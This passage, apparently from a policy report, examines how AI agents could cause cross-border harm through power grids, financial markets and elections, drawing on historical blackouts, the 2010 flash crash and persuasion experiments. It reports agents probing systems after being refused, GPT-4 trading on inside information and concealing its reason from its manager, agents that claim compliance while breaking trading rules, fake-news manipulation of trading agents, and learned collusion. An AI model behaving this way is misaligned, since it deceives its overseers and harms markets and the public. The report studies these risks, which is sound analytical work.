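Models are getting better at planning such attacks. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three of ten models produced successful attack plans for industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts. Sabin adds that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. An agent that kept probing a plant's control system after being refused, as some agents did with websites, might disrupt the plant without ever getting in.

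### How a local fault crosses a border

A grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to produce what customers use at every moment. Across most of continental Europe, generators turn in step and produce a current that alternates 50 times a second (50 Hz). This frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the generators slow down slightly, and rises when there is a surplus. ACER (2026), the EU agency for energy regulators, warns that an imbalance can lead to blackouts if it isn't corrected quickly. It lists 22 EU countries that share this frequency, from Portugal to Estonia, so the loss of a large plant in Spain also slows generators in Poland.

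Sharing a grid normally makes supply safer, because every country's reserves help. The danger comes largely from protective equipment. If a line carries too much current, a relay disconnects it before it is damaged, and its power immediately shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Generators also disconnect when the frequency or voltage leaves the range they can tolerate. Each device protects its own equipment but can leave the rest of the grid worse off.

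Operators have two main defences. They run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or plant, which engineers call the N-1 rule. If the frequency still falls too far, automatic devices cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. This is called load shedding.

### Three European blackouts

The three blackouts in the table show only how damage spreads through a grid, since AI agents caused none of them. Grid operators investigated all three through their European association, which was called UCTE during the first two and is now called ENTSO-E.

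| | Italy, September 2003 | Continental Europe, November 2006 | Spain and Portugal, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it began | Switzerland | Northern Germany | Spain |
| Time until the grid split | 12 seconds after a second line failed | About 15 seconds after the first overloaded line disconnected | 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation |
| Who lost power | Mainland Italy and Sicily | Over 15 million households | All of mainland Spain and Portugal |
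| Return to normal | Nearly 5 hours in the north, about 18 in Sicily | Under 2 hours | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |

UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the blackout in Italy unfolded. At 03:01 current jumped from a Swiss line to a tree, and the line disconnected. A second line, over the San Bernardino pass, then took on a load it could carry for only about 15 minutes. The Swiss operators did not know about this time limit. At 03:11 they phoned Rome and asked Italy to reduce its imports by 300 MW. Italy had done so by 03:21, but the reduction was too small. At 03:25 current also jumped from the second line to a tree, probably because the line had sagged from the heat. The remaining lines into Italy then disconnected, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes later.

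UCTE concluded that the Swiss should have asked Italy to switch off its storage plants' pumps, which were using about 3,500 MW. It also found that no cyberattack was involved.

The countries could not agree on who was at fault. SFOE, the Swiss energy office, called the events on the Swiss lines the trigger rather than the cause and criticised Italy's slow response. AEEG and CRE (2004), the Italian and French regulators, say a joint inquiry failed because the Swiss wanted the grid companies to take part, which the two regulators thought would compromise its independence. These authorities had a detailed timeline and knew which companies were involved. Investigators of a blackout caused by an AI agent might have neither kind of information, particularly if a foreign developer held the agent's logs.

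The 2006 grid disturbance began after a shipyard asked the German operator E.ON Netz to switch off a high-voltage line so that the cruise ship *Norwegian Pearl* could pass down the River Ems to the North Sea. According to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, E.ON Netz agreed to switch the line off three hours earlier than planned but told neighbouring operators only that evening. Its staff judged, without doing the calculations, that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule.

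About half an hour after the switching, a line to the neighbouring company RWE was close to its limit. Staff connected two parts of a substation, expecting the current on the line to fall by about 80 amperes. It rose by 67, and the line disconnected. More disconnections followed, and the grid split into three parts. The western part, which included Portugal, Spain, France and Italy, was suddenly short of 8,940 MW, about 5% of its generation. Its frequency fell to about 49 Hz in eight seconds.

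Automatic devices and operators then cut off about 17,000 MW of consumption, nearly twice the missing imports. They had to cut so much because about 10,900 MW of generation had also disconnected. Much of it came from small plants that operators did not directly control, including 60% of the wind power running in the western part. Many of these plants disconnected together because they had similar settings and faced the same drop in frequency, though nobody had designed them to do so.

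The 2025 blackout was different because the problem was voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes a rapid rise in voltage that made generators in Spain disconnect. Many of them had been absorbing reactive power, which does no useful work and raises the voltage when there is too much of it, so their disconnection pushed the voltage higher and made further disconnections more likely. Load shedding is meant for power shortages, so it couldn't stop this cascade.

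ENTSO-E found several causes. Spanish wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, some conventional plants gave less support than the rules required, and operators had to switch certain voltage-reducing devices by hand. Some plants could also change their output almost instantly. Generators in Portugal stayed connected until seconds before the collapse, but the whole mainland lost power. In France, the disturbance was brief and confined to a small area near the border, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of consumption and Portugal lost 5,900 MW.

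JRC, the European Commission's research centre, saw a common pattern in the Italian blackout and others of that period, in which a trivial first event combined with other weaknesses. An agent could plausibly cause such an event, such as by switching off the wrong line. The state of the grid at that moment would mostly determine whether a neighbouring country then lost power. The agent would not need to contact any foreign computer, because the harm would cross the border through the power lines.

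The blackouts also show how little time people have once a cascade begins. In 2003 and 2006, operators had roughly half an hour to prevent the collapse, then a few seconds in which they could do nothing. An agent that spotted the danger during that half hour could be very useful, so faster software on the grid could bring benefits as well as risks.

### Half a million cars on one price signal

An agent can affect a grid without access to a control room if it controls enough of the devices that use electricity. Suppose a US company sells an agent that charges electric cars in continental Europe when power is cheapest. The price drops at midnight, and the agents start charging 500,000 cars at 7 kW each:

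500,000 × 7 kW = 3,500,000 kW = 3.5 GW

The problem is an interaction failure because it comes from all the agents acting at once. No agent has made a mistake, and every owner gets cheap electricity.

Operators keep several layers of reserves for sudden imbalances. The first layer reacts automatically within seconds, and slower ones then take over. The slower layers include plants that operators call on by hand, which have at most 15 minutes to respond, according to ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*. ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* gives the size of the first layer as 3,000 MW in either direction. This figure represents the worst combination of outages that operators expect, according to Luxembourg's regulator, ILR (2025). The jump from the cars would exceed the first layer by about a sixth, and around 429,000 cars would be enough to match that layer.

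The 3 GW figure comes from an older rule, which was replaced in the operators' agreement in December 2025 by a calculation based on probabilities. The reserve is probably still at least 3 GW and may now be larger. In comments on a draft that ENTSO-E (2023) published, the French power company EDF described the reserve as the larger of two values, one of which was 3 GW.

A jump above 3 GW would not necessarily cause a blackout. As a rough comparison, the western part of the grid lost about 4.9% of its supply in the 2006 blackout, and its frequency fell by about 1 Hz. The whole grid was generating about 274 GW that evening, so an extra 3.5 GW from the cars would have been about 1.3% of the total. If frequency fell in proportion, it would drop by about 0.26 Hz, to 49.74 Hz. In 2006 the usual rule was to switch off storage pumps at 49.5 Hz and start cutting off customers near 49 Hz.

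This is only an estimate. In 2006, load shedding limited the fall while power plants that disconnected made it worse, and Europe's mix of power stations has changed since. The estimate suggests that a healthy grid could absorb the cars, but a grid that had just lost a large plant might not.

The cars' location also matters. If all 500,000 were in northern Italy and foreign plants supplied the extra power, the lines over the Alps would have to carry another 3.5 GW. That is more than half of the 6.4 GW that Italy had agreed to import across its northern border on the night of the 2003 blackout. The 2025 blackout is another reason not to treat 3 GW as a safe limit, because its three main losses of generation totalled only about 2 GW. If the price rose again and all the cars stopped charging at once, the grid would have a sudden surplus, and local voltages could rise.

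Staggering the starts would be the cheapest remedy. If the company spread them evenly over half an hour, about 278 cars would begin charging each second, adding just under 2 MW. Power stations could match that increase much more easily. The company could add a random delay to its software, but it would have to know about the problem, and its customers might lose a few minutes of the cheapest power.

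Local limits would help too. If a grid company temporarily limited each charger to 3.5 kW, the jump would be cut in half, to 1.75 GW. The limit would also protect transformers in residential streets, which might overload long before Europe's grid frequency changed noticeably.

Whether the jump was forecast may matter even more than its size. ENTSO-E (2012) distinguishes imbalances caused by the market, which fade after some minutes, from those caused by a failed plant, which last until other plants replace the missing power. If the cars' electricity supplier had bought power for midnight in advance, power stations would already be increasing their output, and only a short mismatch would remain. If nobody had expected the charging, the shortage would be more like one caused by a failed plant.

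Operators could also bring in slower reserves or ask large customers to use less, if they knew what was happening. In 2006 most of them had no live data from small plants on local networks. They could similarly lack information about a foreign company's charging schedule.

The grid's frequency may already be off its 50 Hz target when demand jumps. ENTSO-E's *LFC Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 13,922 minutes in 2025 when the frequency was more than 0.05 Hz from its target, or about 2.6% of the year. The limit is 15,000 minutes. Most such deviations are harmless, but a jump in demand during one would leave less room for error.

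### Simulated attacks through household devices

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who controlled many air conditioners and heaters over the internet. In their model of the Polish grid in the summer of 2008, a 1% increase in demand set off a cascade of failures that cut off 86% of the load. To cause that increase, the attacker would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners, fewer than half the number of cars in the example above.

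In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) simulated similar attacks on a large North American grid and modelled in detail how its protective equipment would react. Their results were more reassuring because, although the attacks could split the grid and force it to shed load, the protections prevented a complete blackout in many cases.

Huang and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for a well-run grid, since real grids have these protections. But the European cases show that protections can fail to help, or add to the damage. Both studies assume an attacker. Charging agents that followed a price would not be looking for the grid's weakest point, though they might reach it by accident.

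Data centres could cause similar jumps, because training AI models can make their power use spike. *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a warning that attackers might exploit this by hijacking cloud accounts. A data centre is a single large customer, unlike half a million cars, so a grid company can set conditions before connecting it.

### Advice and direct control

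In a control room, the risk depends heavily on whether an agent advises or acts. An agent that advises might suggest which line to switch, and a person would check the suggestion and decide. An agent with direct control would send the command itself.

There is still little public evidence about language-model agents in grid operation, and most of it comes from model grids. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) connected language models to conventional engineering software. The agents had to find the cheapest safe way to run standard test grids and check whether each grid could survive the loss of a line. They reported correct solutions with every language model they tried.

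Much of this success probably comes from having engineering software do the calculations while the language model decides which ones to run. But test grids have complete data and known answers, so the result does not establish the error rate in a real control room, where a measurement may be missing or a neighbouring operator may have changed its plans.

When staff made the substation decision in 2006, they expected the current to fall, but it rose. An agent that guessed from similar past cases could make the same mistake, and a tired operator might accept its advice. An agent could have warned the staff if it had calculated the current first and had the protection settings at both ends of the line. RWE had supplied the lower limit for its end, but E.ON Netz's staff did not take it into account.

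Some grid operators have begun trying generative AI. In July 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that California's grid operator was preparing a trial of software to help its staff analyse outage reports. The software would advise staff, but a mistake could still do harm if nobody checked it. It is unclear whether any operator has let a language-model agent switch high-voltage equipment without a person's approval.

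Relays and first-layer reserves have long controlled the grid directly, without waiting for a person, because a cascade spreads too fast for a person to respond. They follow fixed rules, so engineers can calculate in advance how they will react to a given frequency. Engineers can't predict as reliably what an agent will do when it chooses its own actions.

An agent needs much weaker permissions to control customers' devices. A driver can let an agent control a car charger without asking the grid operator, so a foreign company could gain control of 3.5 GW one customer at a time.

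## Finance: evidence from markets, experiments and supervisors

An AI agent with a trading account can move prices in another country without accessing any computer there, because exchanges in different countries trade the same or closely related assets, and a fall on one tends to lower prices on the others. Firms in many countries may also run agents on the same few models, which could lead the agents to buy or sell at the same time. Some payments and withdrawals are hard to reverse, so the money may be impossible to recover by the time anyone notices a mistake or a theft.

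### From a sale in New York to a loss in Toronto

Suppose a fund in London tells an agent to reduce the fund's risk, and the agent decides to sell 400,000 shares in a mining company. The shares trade in New York and Toronto, at the equivalent of $50 in each.

1. The agent sends the whole order to New York. Buyers there are offering $50 for 50,000 shares, $49.80 for another 100,000 and $49.50 for another 250,000. The order uses up all these offers, and the best remaining one is $49.
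2. A trading firm's software detects that the shares are now cheaper in New York than in Toronto. It buys in New York and sells in Toronto, which earns the firm the difference and pushes the Toronto price down too. This is called arbitrage.
3. Some investors in Toronto have left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. The fall triggers them, and their sales lower the price further.
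4. Firms that normally stand ready to buy see a sudden drop that they can't explain, and some withdraw. With fewer buyers left, each new sale moves the price more.

If a stop-loss order sells a Canadian saver's shares at $47 and the price is back at $50 an hour later, the saver has lost $3 a share because of a decision an agent made in London, even though the agent never dealt with anyone in Canada.

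Most large sales don't end this way, because other investors see a bargain and buy. Arbitrage usually helps too, by letting buyers in Toronto absorb part of a sale in New York. The danger depends mainly on the size of the sale relative to the number of willing buyers at that moment.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) reproduces the key part of their summary.

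At 2:32 pm in New York, when prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. It set its algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

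High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. They rarely hold many, so they soon began reselling them, often to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes official figures showing that, in 14 seconds just before the lowest point, these traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

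All this trading counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a 9% rule sells 9,000 in the next. If traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the rule sells 18,000, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared. The algorithm finished selling in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had used manual trading and algorithms that also considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

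Arbitrage then carried the fall from futures to shares. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official description of what followed. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and most had recovered by 3:08.

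The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), defended the order as genuine hedging and pointed out that it made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The daily figure is correct but not very informative, because the algorithm did all its selling within 20 minutes on a day when buyers were scarce.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trades of more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. They classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The relationship between their trading and price movements did not change significantly while prices fell, although slower market makers did change their pattern. The high-frequency software traded much as it did on other days, and its usual trading was far too small to absorb an order for 75,000 contracts, so the crash could happen without a malfunction.

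This analysis only partly confirms the official account, because the two are not independent. The regulators drew on an early version of the paper, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, treats the crash as a precedent for harm from interacting agents, since no individual system malfunctioned. In that sense, an interaction failure set off a cascade. But the lack of a malfunction does not mean nobody made a mistake, since someone chose an algorithm that ignored the price on a day when traders were very nervous.

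The fall also reached Canada. A review by IIROC (2010), which then oversaw Canadian securities dealers, found that Canadian prices began to fall, and later to recover, two minutes after US prices. Several electronic traders quickly withdrew, and stop-loss orders contributed heavily to the deepest falls. According to Investment Executive, IIROC concluded that unusual trading in one jurisdiction "can easily and very quickly spread" to others.

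Canadian conditions mattered too, because sellers had outnumbered buyers in most of the affected shares since the morning. IIROC found no mistaken orders, computer faults or futures trading that started the Canadian fall, so the E-mini order affected Canada at most indirectly, through US share prices. Even so, the two-minute delay and the withdrawal of traders are good evidence that when automated selling deepens a fall in one country, it can cause losses in another, though they don't show how often an AI agent would start such a fall.

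### What agents change

The mutual fund's algorithm followed a one-sentence rule, so investigators could work out what it would do at any trading volume. AI agents are much less predictable. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), existing oversight of trading software assumes that the logic is written down, that the firm's own books contain the system's entire memory, and that the system gives the same output for the same input until somebody changes it.

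Language-model agents break all three. Their written explanations for trades may not match what caused the decisions. They keep memories that can affect later orders. In one series of repeated tests, the most advanced models were only 50% to 96% consistent on identical inputs. The model's supplier may also update it while the trading firm changes nothing.

An agent may even break a rule without being told to. In another experiment that Ren and colleagues review, researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs it traded on that information, and it seldom told its manager the real reason for the trade. GPT-4 is an old model, so the experiment shows that agents can behave this way, but not how often current ones do.

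An agent could be safer in some ways. Unlike the 2010 algorithm, it might notice that buyers were disappearing and stop selling. Language models are also too slow for high-frequency trading because they often take seconds to answer, so they are more likely to decide what to sell and leave the selling to conventional software. But an agent making that decision could still have chosen the algorithm with the 9% rule.

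### Many firms, one model

Prices can be fairly accurate even if many traders are wrong, because some pay too much and others too little. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this reasoning assumes the errors are independent.

Suppose 100 funds in a dozen countries use agents, and each agent has a 10% chance of misreading a certain headline and selling. If the errors are independent, about 10 funds will sell, and almost never more than 30. If all 100 use the same model and react the same way, there is a 90% chance that none sells and a 10% chance that all do. The average number of sellers is the same in both cases, but only the second case threatens the market. Each fund could miss this risk even if it tested its own agent thoroughly.

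Real agents would fall between these extremes, since firms give them different instructions and data. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, warns that similar training data and reasoning could lead agents to similar strategies. It describes the resulting risks as mechanistically plausible rather than observed.

The experiments on herding seem to disagree, but both findings may be right. Ren and colleagues report that in tests by the US Federal Reserve, language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. An agent could ignore what other traders do and still react as they do to the same document. A test of whether agents copy one another would then miss the danger.

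If agents at many firms read the same news feed, an attacker could also affect them all with one false story. In one attack that Ren and colleagues describe, researchers generated fake financial news and refined it according to the agent's reactions. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7% changed the trade. The experiment did not test whether one story could affect agents at many firms.

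Real share prices also give an indirect hint that many traders may be acting on the same reading of the news. One study found that a language model's reading of headlines predicted the next day's returns, but that the predictions became less useful as more traders used such models. However, it is usually good for prices to reflect news faster, so the finding is not evidence of dangerous herding.

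### Bubbles in simulated markets

Using different models might seem the obvious remedy. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a market with six agents and 50 periods, copied from an earlier experiment with people. In each period the agents forecast the price of an asset, and the market price follows from their average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

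The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the dividends are worth. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so high forecasts are largely self-fulfilling. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

When all six agents used the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, one of them in only 40% of its runs. With three others, prices stayed at or very near 60. When six different models traded in one market, bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own. Some of the more capable models stopped forecasting 60 once following the trend proved more profitable. When one Gemini-3-Flash agent joined five copies of a model prone to bubbles, it earned more than they did and made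 the price swings worse. A GPT-5 Mini agent in the same position reduced the swings.

The result gives less reason to expect that a mixture of models will keep a market stable. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment also produced bubbles, so the result does not show that agents are worse than people. Real markets have far more than six participants, and their prices depend on actual orders as well as forecasts.

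Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, built a simulated market closer to a real exchange. They tested 14 models, in markets of either 20 agents running the same model or 24 agents split between two models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and placed buy and sell orders in an auction over 20 rounds. A share was worth 14, the average dividend of 0.7 divided by the 5% interest rate.

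The agents tended to expect recent price movements to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. Bubbles shrank when instructions discouraged such habits and grew when instructions encouraged them. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could use similar instructions to stabilise markets. That might help, but a badly chosen instruction that reached many firms through a common supplier could destabilise them. Ren and colleagues also cite a test in which agents quoted the rules and sounded compliant but still placed orders that broke them, so limits on the orders themselves seem more reliable than instructions.

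The simulated exchange banned borrowing and short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price). Both can strongly affect how large a real bubble grows. The experiment is therefore good evidence that instructions change how agents trade, but poor evidence about the size of any future bubble.

### Collusion without communication

Agents could also harm foreign investors while the market looks calm. Researchers have found that pricing software can learn to keep the prices of goods high, and Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found something similar in a simulated financial market. Their trading programs had private information about an asset and used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error which actions earned the most. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that the programs learned to hold back from trading on what they knew, and so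 earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication.

The programs came to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. In some markets, each program learned that trading aggressively would provoke the others to do the same, so that everyone earned less. This works only if prices are not too efficient and the information gap is not too large. In other markets, the programs had simply picked up the same bias against aggressive trading, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". This bias can last even in an efficient market.

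Prices in the simulation became less informative, and trading became harder for everyone else. On a real exchange, anyone who traded there would bear the cost, including pension funds from other countries. It is uncertain whether this would happen in real markets, where new competitors arrive and conditions keep changing. The programs were also not language-model agents. But the shared bias is still a reason to worry about common models, because programs can develop it without any strategy if they learn the same wrong lesson.

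### What supervisors cannot yet measure

Financial authorities warned about some of these risks before agents were in wide use. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether they needed new safeguards against flash crashes driven by AI. A month later the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of major economies, warned that firms' use of the same models and data could make markets move together. It also called for better data on how financial firms use AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that AI systems might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to cause them. These warnings were forecasts, and the Board's call for better data shows that the authorities had limited ability to check them.

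Ren and colleagues report that in April 2026 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator replaced their main guidance on the risks of financial models. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, is stricter and holds firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they buy from others.

Another problem is that the records show what an agent ordered but not why, and no single firm's records could reveal whether agents at 20 firms sold for the same reason. Economists have standard measures of herding, but none of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed applied them to agents trading in live markets. Some agents already trade with real money. In a public contest called Alpha Arena, six advanced models traded cryptocurrency derivatives and most of them lost money, but six traders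 are far too few to show how thousands would affect a market.

A supervisor would at least need to know which model and version generated each order. If a market fall began in London and spread to Toronto, the Canadian supervisor might need that information from firms it does not regulate.

### The Binance theft and money that is hard to recover

A bank can sometimes cancel a mistaken payment, but this becomes harder once the recipient has moved the money abroad. Correct payments can also do damage. Suppose 400 companies each keep $20 million at the same foreign bank, and their agents all read a false report that it is failing. If they withdraw everything within an hour, the bank has to find $8 billion and may fail even though the report was wrong. People have caused bank runs too, so the main difference with agents would be that there is less time to correct the rumour.

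Cryptocurrency transfers are especially hard to undo. In late October 2026 hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that investigators and companies had frozen about $3 billion by 2 November. Several platforms argued that they were decentralised and could not block transactions.

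The thieves moved the money through about 12,000 wallets, or cryptocurrency accounts, and used a new one every 25 seconds. If a company took ten minutes to approve a freeze, the money could pass through another 24 wallets in that time. Tom Robinson, co-founder of the tracing firm Elliptic, thought the thieves probably used conventional automation with human oversight, not an AI agent.

AI played a more direct part in the break-in. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports that Binance said the hackers had used one of the company's internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that they had tampered with a software download for developers. According to Binance, these methods together helped the hackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets.

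Sources disagree about how much the tool mattered. Binance lists it among several causes of the breach. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The group's record also suggests that it did not depend on AI. The FBI also blames the group for stealing $1.4 billion from the Dubai exchange Bybit in 2025, and Greig's account of that theft mentions no AI. Still, a tool with wide access inside a company could save attackers a great deal of time.

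Outsiders can't settle this yet. Binance first blamed a single engineer's laptop and later found more points of entry, and its chief executive said the attackers had destroyed their software and traces as they went. Binance also has an interest in presenting the attack as unusually sophisticated. If the FBI is right about who did it, this was a cross-border crime, and an AI tool had some part in it. The attack doesn't show that an agent could have robbed the exchange without human direction.

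## Elections: evidence from persuasion experiments and exposed campaigns

Dias's 2025 brief named electoral interference as one of its two examples of cross-border harm. A foreign AI agent could attempt it without breaking into anything, by influencing voters through what they read. The agent might persuade people to support a candidate, give them wrong information about how to vote, or run enough false accounts to make an opinion look more popular than it is.

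Researchers have measured persuasion in large experiments and wrong answers in tests of chatbots, but the evidence on AI-run false accounts is weaker. Most public information about these accounts comes from a company whose model the operators used, and no one seems to have measured how the accounts affected a vote.

### What an agent adds to a text generator

Suppose a company abroad takes a contract to make a city's voters dislike their mayor. A text generator could write the posts, but an employee would still have to open the accounts, paste the posts in and check which ones did well. An agent with a web browser could do those jobs too. It would keep a file on each account with the invented person's age, street and past remarks, post at plausible hours, and adjust later posts based on the replies. If a complaint about potholes got 40 replies and an accusation of bribery got two, the agent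 would have all the accounts complain about potholes the next morning.

A few false accounts can have a large effect in a small community. In a neighbourhood group where 60 residents regularly write, 15 false accounts would make up a fifth of the active accounts, and readers could easily mistake their posts for a shift in local opinion.

### The persuasion experiments

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, December 2025). In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They told the chatbots to be polite and rely on facts.

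Americans who had talked with the Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked with the Trump chatbot. The equivalent figure for Trump was 2.2 points. The effects were larger in Canada (8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre) and in Poland (9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and about 6 for Karol Nawrocki). The effects may have been smaller in the US because fewer Americans still had an open mind about their candidates.

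These gaps include movement in both directions. When the researchers compared the same Americans before and after the conversation, the chatbots had gained about two votes per hundred people for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. The American chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they promoted slightly more likely to say they would vote, but had no significant effect on turnout among the other candidate's supporters.

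According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the immediate persuasive effects were much larger than studies usually find for political advertising, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

A related study in Science, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered political issues, such as immigration and health care, instead of candidates. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

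The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to present facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which gives little support to the common fear that AI will exploit each voter's particular weaknesses.

The informative models were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims the researchers checked were accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimate that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

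The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that makes 25 claims in a few minutes probably runs out of good ones and starts making false ones.

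Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in the Nature experiments, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The researchers had told the models to stick to facts, so a campaign could spread falsehoods about a foreign election without intending to.

With extra training, a small open model became as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o, so a foreign group would not need a leading company's model.

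### How much of this would reach an election

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Models that had to write as slowly and briefly as a person were only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against the AI. This fits the earlier finding that most of the models' persuasive effect comes from the volume of information they provide.

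In the same study, which has the longest follow-up, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. A foreign campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before polling day, or keep reaching them.

Other research suggests that a chatbot's advantage depends on what it is compared with. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, so a current one might do better. But campaigns can already buy advertisements, which take much less of a voter's time than a chatbot does.

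Evidence suggests that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell researchers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI had sizeable effects on actions such as signing a real petition with a name and email address. These effects may not carry over to voting, because a person can sign a petition seconds after the conversation ends but may not vote until weeks later.

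All these experiments paid people to take part, so participants had agreed to discuss politics and they read the replies. Getting that attention is a campaign's hardest problem, since people on a social network can scroll past and most probably would. Participants in the Nature experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but this difference may matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

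The number of votes a chatbot can gain depends heavily on how many people it reaches. Suppose a foreign AI agent gets 1% of a country's 10 million voters, or 100,000 people, into a ten-minute conversation. If it gains two votes per hundred people, as the Harris chatbot did, it gains 2,000 votes, or about 670 if only a third of the effect lasts until polling day. That could decide a very close race but hardly any other, and finding 100,000 strangers willing to chat would be difficult.

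Voters would come to a popular foreign chatbot on their own. If 3 million of those voters discussed the election with it and it argued for one candidate just as openly, that candidate would gain 60,000 votes before the effect faded. Journalists and researchers would probably notice such open bias. Still, on these figures, a company with millions of users could have far more influence than a hidden network of accounts.

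### The forecast of AI "swarms"

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions as they happen. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

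The article is an argument based on other research, not an experiment. Its 22 authors include Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who also worked on the British persuasion study, so it is not entirely independent of that work. The article separates trends from projections, and the table sorts its main claims the same way.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
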